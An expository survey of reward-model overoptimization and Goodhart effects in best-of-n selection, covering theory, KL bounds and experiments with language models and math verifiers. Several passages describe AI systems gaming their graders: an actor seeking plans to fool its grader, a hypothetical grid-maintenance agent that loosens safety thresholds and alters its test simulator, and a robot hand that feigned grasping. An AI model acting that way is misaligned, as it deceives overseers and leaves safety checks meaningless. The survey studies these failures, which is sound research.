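The true score peaks at around 40 samples. By about 350 samples it has fallen below zero, roughly the score of a single unselected answer, and with enough samples it approaches −5. The best ordinary answer improves very slowly, roughly with the square root of log n, while the chance of an exploit at first grows almost in proportion to n. Going from 100 samples to 200 adds 0.17 to the best ordinary answer's score and nearly doubles the chance of an exploit.

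Rarer exploits delay the decline. If only one sample in a million were an exploit, the peak would come at about 20,000 samples, and few systems draw that many for one question. Raising the exploit's proxy score even further, from 10 points to the 10 million that Turner's schoolboy gets for his blackboard symbols, would make no difference, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

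*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four kinds by what breaks the link between the measure and the goal.

| Goodhart effect | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors that happen to be high | The three worthless options above |
| Extremal | Selection reaches unusual cases, where the measure no longer follows the goal | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
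| Causal | Someone intervenes in a way that changes the measure without changing the goal to match | A teacher who alters students' grades |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with a goal of its own, takes advantage of the measure | People who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" says that selection alone can produce regressional and extremal effects, while causal effects require someone to intervene in the system and adversarial effects require a second agent. Plain best-of-n only selects, so it is open to the first two. When a rare answer exploits the reward model, the effect is extremal, because the model's score tracks quality well among ordinary answers but fails completely among the highest-scoring ones.

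Gao and colleagues applied the same four categories to their experiments and expected extremal effects to explain most of the decline. For example, a reward model might learn from its training examples that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They classed a related problem as causal. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may come to reward length itself, and selection then yields longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably not call this causal, because the system picks out long answers without lengthening them. The label matters little here, because Gao and colleagues expected the problem to behave like regressional error.

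Turner's actor is an adversarial case because it looks for plans that fool its grader. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not hold for more capable ones. In the example above, an adversarial proposer would produce exploits more often. If one in ten of its answers were an exploit, instead of one in a thousand, the chance of returning an exploit at n = 10 would rise from 1% to 65%.

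### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Real graders make errors of many sizes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the outcome of extreme selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

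Suppose true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer has a proxy score of 20. If the errors have the same distribution, the likeliest explanation is a true score of 10 and an error of 10, because two deviations of 10 are far more probable than a single deviation of 20. If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, with the chance of an error larger than x falling as 1/x³, a true score of 0 with an error of 20 is about 10²⁰ times as likely as an even split, so a very high proxy score is evidence of little besides a very large error.

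Kwa and colleagues proved this for a system that accepts only answers that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. They assumed that the error is independent of the true score.

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than above) and the true score has a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected true score of the accepted answers falls back to the proposer's ordinary average.
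- If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the true score has no upper limit, the expected true score grows without limit.

Best-of-n is close to this system, since its winner typically comes from the top 1/n of the proposer's answers.

An exponential tail is the borderline case. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as e⁻ˣ, an answer that is one point better needs one point less error to reach a given score, so it is e (about 2.7) times as likely to reach it. That ratio is the same whether the score is 20 or 40, so beyond a certain level, higher scores no longer indicate better answers. With normally distributed true scores, the expected true score levels off at 1.

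*Whether or Where?* (2026) calculates how fast best-of-n approaches these limits. With errors whose tail falls as 1/x³, the advantage over a single unselected answer eventually halves each time n grows eightfold. With normally distributed errors and a true score that has a maximum, the answers' shortfall from that maximum shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so halving it requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 100 samples to 100 million.

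El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish between a weak and a strong form of the law. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases, so choosing the top score is worse than choosing a merely high one.

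"Catastrophic Goodhart" means only that extreme selection ends up no better than no selection at all. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post about the same mathematics, explains that unlimited losses cannot arise under its assumptions. If errors are unrelated to quality, the answers with the largest errors are of average quality. The exploit in the earlier example was both badly overrated and bad, with a true score of −5. Selection can end up below the starting point only if bad answers tend to have larger errors.

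### When errors depend on quality

Errors that depend on quality can also spoil selection when no tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exactly right about any answer with a true score outside the range from −1 to 1, and makes normal errors with a variance of 4 inside it. The grader is unbiased at every level of quality. Even so, only about one answer in a billion gets a proxy score above 6 on merit, while about one in 800 gets there from inside the noisy range. Raising the threshold further never pushes the expected true score much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better answers in the noisy range need less error to pass, which makes the limit 1.)

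*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) applies the same idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Whether best-of-n selects a correct answer depends on whether correct or incorrect answers are more common at the very top of the score range. Incorrect answers can outnumber correct ones there, even with a lower average score, if their scores vary enough.

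For example, suppose half the answers are correct and scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Correct answers score higher on average, and picking the higher-scoring of two random answers raises the chance of a correct one from 50% to 59%. But a score above 5 is almost 200 times as likely to belong to a wrong answer as to a correct one, so with enough samples the top-scoring answer will nearly always be wrong.

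Some kinds of dependence are less damaging. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent and finds that, in its model, dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails. The example from Kwa and colleagues shows that this does not hold for every form of dependence.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then used an automated attack to search for text that Starling would overrate. The best result scored 2.2, compared with an average of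 0.3, and the Llama model would almost never have written it.

These tests suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, though they cannot rule out rare exploits. A sample of 16,000 would probably contain about 16 one-in-1,000 exploits, but would have less than a 2% chance of containing a one-in-a-million exploit. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, more selection should always help, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality. They also mention that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier tails than the open ones.

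### What a limit on KL divergence can prevent

Developers who penalize KL divergence during training hope to contain the reward model's errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, limiting the divergence does not guarantee any improvement in the true score. However high the target proxy score and however strict the limit, some policy (a rule for choosing what to write) meets both while the average true score barely changes.

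The policy cheats very rarely but gets an extremely high proxy score when it does. Suppose the chance of a proxy score above x is 1/x³, so that a score above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy raises that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by more than 10, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If the proxy scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

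The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they expect trouble if developers hold the KL divergence to a fixed value while the errors are heavy-tailed. Training could then keep raising the average score by making rare cheating more extreme, which adds little to the KL divergence, while ordinary answers get worse.

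Best-of-n cannot produce this policy at any practical n. It can raise a probability at most n-fold, so going from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ would take at least 10 trillion samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for a broad class of tails that includes some heavy ones but not power laws. For that class, the expected proxy score under best-of-n can grow no faster than a fixed power of log n. This rules out the most severe form of the problem, but the true score can still fall while the proxy score stays within the bound.

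### How much a safe objective would have to specify

The results so far take the grader's errors as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to communicate before a very capable agent could safely maximize a fixed objective. Their model is closer to Turner's actor and grader than anything in the best-of-n literature.

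The designer has a true reward function r\*, which gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives a proxy, r̂, that the designer specified in advance, perhaps in code or through human comparisons. The agent then learns exactly how likely each of its policies is to produce each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives consequentialist because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

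They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the performance levels of two ignorant agents. One is a robot with an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective and would rearrange the world into something nobody wants. In the situations they consider, maximizing the random objective yields a true value near zero, and the harmless robot does much better.

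Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(s ‖ ε)

Here s is the safety threshold, and ε is the average true value from maximizing a random objective, plus half its standard deviation. D(s ‖ ε) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that lands heads with probability ε. Finally, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single easiest outcome to reach if it tried.

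The factor 1/p can make the bound very large. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If the proxy correctly identifies one good outcome but the agent cannot reach it, the agent will choose the reachable outcome that the proxy rates highest, and that rating may be wrong. The proxy therefore has to be right about a long list of roughly 1/p fallbacks.

With the invented values s = 0.5, ε = one in a million and p = one in a billion, the divergence is about 9 bits, so the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits of information. A human choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 9 billion comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on at most 100,000. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent for which a single outcome could take terabytes to describe and the list of fallbacks could contain millions or billions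 of outcomes.

One example of the danger is a hypothetical agent that maintains the software for an electrical grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could easily forbid this scheme once someone had thought of it, but there are too many such schemes to list in advance.

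### How far the bound depends on independent rewards

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would give no information about any other blackout. This is a very strong assumption, because reward models are useful only to the extent that they generalize from the examples people have judged to new ones. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can bring about.

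Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. One judgement now covers a whole group, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach the easiest group. They argue that this may not help much. If similar outcomes are about equally attainable, an agent that cannot reach one outcome in a group probably cannot reach the others, so p stays tiny.

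That argument works for narrow groups but looks weak for broad ones. "The grid runs normally all year" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent can very likely reach at least one of them. If p rises to one half, the minimum in the invented example falls from 9 billion bits to 18. The designer would still have to describe the broad group accurately enough to exclude every disaster, but the theorem does not show that this takes billions of bits. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work. Their bound applies only to objectives fixed in advance, so it does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective while watching the agent.

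### Which parts apply to best-of-n

The lower bound does not apply to best-of-n, because the agent in the theorem knows its environment perfectly and maximizes over all its policies. Best-of-n only chooses among n answers that the proposer wrote unaided, so it will hardly ever return a catastrophic plan if the proposer hardly ever writes one. Marklund and colleagues regard simple or random behaviour as safe for much the same reason, since catastrophe in their model takes great competence.

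A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will score some answers incorrectly, whatever search method is used, and best-of-n sampling will find the more common of these errors.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result, Goldilocks' Law, which fits best-of-n much better. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy will improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimizes it gently enough. Their agent starts from a set of policies that look equally good in advance and shifts toward those with higher proxy scores, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting point. In the proof, the proxy is a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. The initial gain from optimizing it is proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value, so there is no gain if they are all equally good.

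Best-of-n with two samples is a weak optimizer of this kind. If a grader picks the better of any two answers just 51% of the time, the chosen answer is slightly better on average than a random one. But Goldilocks' Law does not show where to stop. In the rare-exploit example, the true score peaked at around 40 samples, while the expected proxy score kept rising, from 3.3 at n = 40 to 8.0 at n = 1,000. An engineer who watched only the proxy score would not have seen the peak.

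## Experiments that select language-model responses with a learned reward model

Researchers need a second, better grader to find where stronger selection starts to make the selected answers worse. Gao and colleagues used their gold model, a large reward model that stood in for human judges, and later experiments have often copied this design. Other researchers paid people to judge the selected answers, which comes closer to measuring what designers want but costs too much to repeat at many values of n.

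### A rise and then a fall

Gao and colleagues used a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters to generate responses to a broad range of instructions. In the gold model's 100,000 comparisons, the response it scored higher always counted as the better one. The researchers kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They shifted the scores so that unselected responses averaged zero.

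As n increased, the average gold score of the selected responses rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). With 100 samples, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34).

### The fitted curve and where it peaks

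Averaged over many questions, the gold scores under best-of-n follow a simple curve:

R = d(a − bd)

Here R is the average gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected responses and the proposer's usual ones. The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The square root is a natural measure of distance because shifting the mean of a normal distribution by s standard deviations gives a KL divergence of s²/2 nats, so d is proportional to s.

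Multiplied out, the formula is a√KL − b·KL. The gain grows with the square root of the divergence and the loss grows in direct proportion to it, so the loss eventually wins. The slope of the curve with respect to d is a − 2bd, which is zero at

d = a/(2b)

The gold score peaks at a²/(4b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 147 samples. The gold score is 1.0 there and falls to about 0.66 by 60,000 samples. If a better reward model halved b, the peak would be twice as high and would come at 16 nats. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples to get there, so a moderate improvement in a grader can keep overoptimization from appearing in any practical test, even though the curve still has a peak.

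Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the gold scores after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after the fact. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy scores.

The measured decline is gentler than in the rare-exploit example, where the chance of returning an exploit at first grew almost in proportion to n. In the fitted curve, the loss grows roughly with the logarithm of n. This may be because exploits are common on some questions and extremely rare on others. Each tenfold increase in n would then expose the proxy's errors on a few more questions, and the average would fall gradually.

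### What moves the peak

As the proxy's parameter count grew, a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the count. The b term fell, so larger proxies produced a gold score that peaked higher and later. Gao and colleagues interpreted the fall in b as a steady improvement in robustness. They attributed the a term partly to regressional error and the b term mostly to extremal error.

More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced the decline, though the constants followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat guessing. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Adding new comparisons helped much more than repeating the old ones. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

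The size of the proposer mattered less than the researchers expected. They compared the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger model wrote better responses before selection and gained less from it, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This makes sense if the proposer's responses don't depend on the grader, since a better proposer then has no particular tendency to produce responses that the grader misjudges. The researchers tested only two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models.

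For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was

R = d(a − b log d)

with different constants. Although reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence, the two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared responses with equal proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold, but it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-n did. Adding a penalty for KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't raise the gold score available at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on the training settings.

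None of these runs tested a proposer that tries to fool its grader, because the models were too weak to do so. Gao and colleagues thought the trends might break down abruptly once models could. The experiments therefore measure what happens when selection happens to pick responses that exploit a grader's errors, whereas Turner's actor looks for those errors deliberately.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

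Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a designer should select responses using a reward model trained on M comparisons. They conclude that if the permitted KL divergence is K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true score with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The designer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses, then has to choose a relevant response. However the designer uses the comparisons, the expected gain over an uninformed choice satisfies

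gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Two separate limits combine to give this bound:

- **Divergence:** An uninformed proposer gets the average true score. Since a shift of s standard deviations costs s²/2 nats, K nats can buy a shift of at most √(2K) standard deviations.
- **Data:** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The designer knows nothing about any other response, so the best possible result is to find the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

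A designer can come close to the bound by comparing every pair in a small pool. A pool of about √(2M) responses needs at most M comparisons, which give the complete ranking if the labels are accurate. If the labels are noisy, the designer can rank responses by their share of wins. For large budgets, choosing the highest-ranked relevant response then gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the bound.

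With σ = 1 and an invented p of 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the maximum gain only from 2.3 to 4.2. The number of samples worth drawing grows much faster. Best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats, so matching K to log(pM) means increasing n roughly in proportion to M.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family as the gold grader. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs, for 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

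For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a straight line in M and 80% for the square root of M. The square root of log M still accounted for around 95% or more when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels. The fit also held when they replaced best-of-n with a smoother method that favours high scores without always taking the highest.

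The returns clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain because log M and its square root have nearly the same shape over this range. Log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation in the first test and did slightly better than its square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root. Because the experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, from two in the smallest training set to 1,000 in the largest, some of the improvement may have come from the greater variety of prompts.

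The theory predicts that the true score levels off. In the proof that the law is achievable, the proxy is the expected true score of each response given the comparisons, so it already accounts for the designer's uncertainty. Selecting harder on such a proxy cannot lower the expected true score. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee, and the true score may fall. Aouad and colleagues fitted their law only to the peaks and did not discuss whether the gold score fell or levelled off beyond them. Their results show how high selection can raise the true score, but not how much harm is done by selecting past the peak.

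### When people judge the winners

Researchers tested best-of-n with human judges before the gold-model experiments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) selected summaries of Reddit posts from as many as 2,048 samples and asked people to compare them with summaries the posters had written. They selected with several learned reward models and also with ROUGE, a standard measure of the overlap in words and phrases between a summary and a reference. As the number of samples grew, human approval of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked earlier and much lower than approval of those selected by any of the reward models, and then fell much faster.

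The same researchers found that light training with reinforcement learning improved the summaries, but with heavy training their quality declined severely and the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. One heavily trained model had moved 250 nats from its starting point, whereas best-of-2,048 moves only 6.6. At equal average reward, people judged summaries from reinforcement learning and best-of-n about equally good, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues later found with a gold model.

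Three other projects measured human approval at particular values of n. *WebGPT* (2021) describes a model that answers questions after searching the web. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) presents GopherCite, which backs each answer with a quotation. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on everyday instructions.

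| System | What people judged | Without selection | With best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | Preferred to an unselected answer from the same model | 50% by definition | 68% (n = 64) |
| GopherCite, factual questions | Answer plausible and supported by its quotation | 50% | 80% (n = 64) |
| GopherCite, requests for explanations | Answer plausible and supported by its quotation | 36% | 58% (n = 64) |
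| AlpacaFarm | Preferred to an answer from OpenAI's Davinci003 | 44% | 51% (n = 16), 50.7% (n = 1,024) |

The gains up to 64 samples are large. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the same pattern for a 52-billion-parameter reward model, with helpfulness ratings improving steadily at 4, 16 and 64 samples. GopherCite was a partial exception, because when its proposer had already been trained with reinforcement learning, the share of explanations that people found plausible fell as the number of samples increased.

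Dubois and colleagues described their human results as rising and then falling, based on curves for best-of-n and two training methods. For best-of-n, the result was 51% at 16 samples and 50.7% at 1,024, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. These figures fit a plateau better than a decline, though 64 times as much sampling still brought no visible benefit.

They also found that the outcome depended on who labelled the training data. With consistent labels from GPT-4, answers kept improving as the number of samples rose to 1,024, but when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels at random, the improvement turned into a decline. They suggested that disagreement among human judges produces worse reward models and so contributes to overoptimization.

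Noisy labels cannot fully explain the decline, because Gao and colleagues saw one with perfectly consistent labels. Most of their proxies were much smaller than AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, and they tested far larger values of n. Consistent labels may have delayed the peak in AlpacaFarm past 1,024 samples.

### Newer and stronger reward models

Recent reward models often select well from small sets of candidates. *PaTaRM* (2025) tested a new type of reward model by having it choose among eight responses, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When a small Qwen3 model wrote the candidates, the 8-billion-parameter version achieved a win rate 5.3 points higher than a conventional reward model of the same size did.

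*Skill-RM* (2026) compared graders on fixed sets of ten responses from a 72-billion-parameter model. On grade-school mathematics problems, its grader chose a correct solution 97.8% of the time. A perfect grader would have scored 97.9%, so the grader's errors made almost no difference. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of programming tasks, the grader scored far below a perfect one.

Neither test increased n to look for a decline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that accuracy stalls or falls beyond roughly 64 to 256 samples, but provides no data. A single range for all graders is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which the peak moved with the proxy's size and training data.

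Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada derived a formula that shows how sensitive the turning point can be when, as in the earlier example, correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers have the wider spread. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 points apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, n\* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers falls to 1.25, n\* jumps to about 80 trillion.

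A test that stops at 10 or 64 samples therefore cannot show whether response quality would start to fall with more samples. This makes no practical difference to someone who will never draw more than 64, but it matters more for predicting what a stronger search would do with the same reward model.

### Errors in the gold model

A gold model lets researchers change the proxy's size, its training data or n while holding everything else fixed, so they can attribute any change in the gold score to what they altered. They also know what the proxy was supposed to learn, because the gold model supplied the labels. With human judges, a fall in approval could come from the proxy's errors or from inconsistency among the judges.

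Some evidence suggests that a reward model can substitute for human judges when selection is light. The *WebGPT* researchers trained a separate 175-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons that the model used for selection had not seen. The separate model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n with up to 64 samples, but the researchers did not rely on it for models trained with reinforcement learning.

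Related graders can share errors, however, which makes a proxy look better than it is. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) measured this effect by choosing the best of 64 summaries with one reward model and scoring the winner with others. Scores from models built on the same pretrained network as the first showed 89% to 94% of the improvement, depending on model size, while scores from models built on different pretrained networks showed only 74% to 80%. The gold model and proxies in the 2022 experiment all came from the GPT-3 family, so its curves may understate the proxies' errors. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing a Llama gold model with Qwen3 proxies.

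A gold model can also be wrong. For the riddle about holes and water, the small proxy selected "A sponge" from 10 samples, but from 30,000 it selected a description of a pothole that lets water through and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored the pothole answer higher, at 0.55 against 0.48, although most people would say that "A sponge" is right and the pothole answer is wrong.

Replacing the gold model with people doesn't remove the problem entirely. GopherCite's human judges checked whether a quotation supported each answer. On a set of questions meant to invite common misconceptions, they approved 59% of the answers, but only 22% were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The judges marked this answer plausible and supported.

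Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment left out this gap between what a judge approves and what people want. Their example was a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the gold model made the same mistake as those human judges, it would have scored the trick as a success.

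## Step-by-step search for mathematical solutions under a learned verifier

Researchers don't need a gold model for mathematics problems with an answer key, so they can select solutions with an imperfect verifier and still measure the true score easily. Many of the experiments use GSM8K or MATH. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021, has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. MATH has high-school competition problems, and researchers often test on the same 500 of them.

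The answer keys contain a few mistakes. Contractors who re-solved a sample of the GSM8K problems disagreed about 1.7% of them, far too few to explain the losses of 20 points or more in some search experiments. Grading by the keys also counts solutions as correct when they reach the right number by bad reasoning.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Cobbe and colleagues had a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model write many solutions to each problem, and a verifier of the same size picked the one it scored highest. The share of problems solved rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. The researchers suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" grows with the size of the search.

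Up to that point, selection helped a great deal. With 100 solutions to choose from, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Results improved further when the highest-ranked solutions voted on the answer. With 3,200 solutions, letting about the top 30 vote worked best, so the single highest-scoring solution was less reliable than the group's vote.

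### Beam search on easy and hard problems

Snell and colleagues tested whether scoring each step would work better than scoring finished solutions. They used PaLM 2-S\*, a Google language model, on the 500 MATH problems. They first trained a process reward model on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, but even best-of-n exploited it easily. GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions, and the researchers suspected that PaLM's solutions were too different, so they switched to a verifier trained on PaLM's own attempts.

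With a small budget, beam search clearly beat best-of-n. As the budget grew toward 256 solutions per problem, the lead shrank, and beam search often fell behind. Lookahead search, which writes a few steps ahead before scoring the current one, generally did worst. Snell and colleagues saw this as a sign that stronger search exploits the verifier more. But looking three steps ahead also quadruples the computation by their accounting, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 parallel solutions.

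The averages combined opposite trends on easier and harder problems. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often PaLM solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. In the next two groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

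The researchers attributed the difference to how often PaLM can solve a problem without search. On easy problems, PaLM already writes correct solutions and the verifier mostly recognizes them, so searching harder mainly favors solutions with irrelevant features that the verifier has learned to reward. On harder problems, PaLM rarely finds a correct solution unaided, and guidance at each step can lead it to one. By choosing the search method according to difficulty, the researchers roughly matched the accuracy of best-of-64 with a budget of 16 generations.

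### Searches that discard correct beginnings

To study what happens inside the search, Yu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to write solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They compared step-level beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes independent solutions without guidance. They guided the search with outcome value models, which predict the final result, and with process reward models, which score each step.

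They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage doesn't account for the final choice among those solutions, so low coverage means that the search produced no correct solution for many problems. Coverage equals the real success rate only when something can reliably identify the correct solution, such as a proof checker or a good set of unit tests.

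On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution. Search was behind when each produced 16 solutions, and it trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The comparison favored search. For each finished solution, search generated eight candidates at every step, so it produced roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling. This helps explain why search led when each method produced one solution, and it makes search's deficit at larger numbers of solutions more striking.

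The table shows how far search with DeepSeekMath led or trailed repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left all problems of that level out of training.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
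| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses at 32 solutions are larger on harder problems. This is probably due in part to how the losses are measured, since the gap between the two methods cannot be wide on easy problems if both solve nearly all of them. Unfamiliar problems made the losses clearly worse for the value model but only slightly worse for the process model.

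This seems to contradict Snell and colleagues, who found that beam search hurt on easy problems and helped on harder ones. But they graded a single final answer, which the verifier helped choose under both methods. If best-of-n produced one correct solution among many on a hard problem but failed to pick it, Snell and colleagues would count a failure, while Yu and colleagues would count a success for repeated sampling.

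To find where the searches went wrong, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the value model and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the search had valid candidates at some step but kept none of them. In the other failures, the model wrote no valid candidates at some step. They did not repeat this count for the process reward model.

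Most of these were real ranking errors, because every candidate the search kept had failed in all of its test completions. They happened most often when few of the candidates were valid. Generating up to 256 candidates for the first step made a valid one available on more problems, but the chance that the verifier selected a valid one barely rose, levelled off or fell.

Yu and colleagues also tried choosing the eight surviving candidates at random, with better odds for those with higher scores. At the most random setting, the share of selections that kept a valid candidate rose by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on the unfamiliar problems. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, the highest-scoring candidate was at most 11% more likely to survive than the lowest, so nearly random selection preserved correct paths better than the verifier's ranking did.

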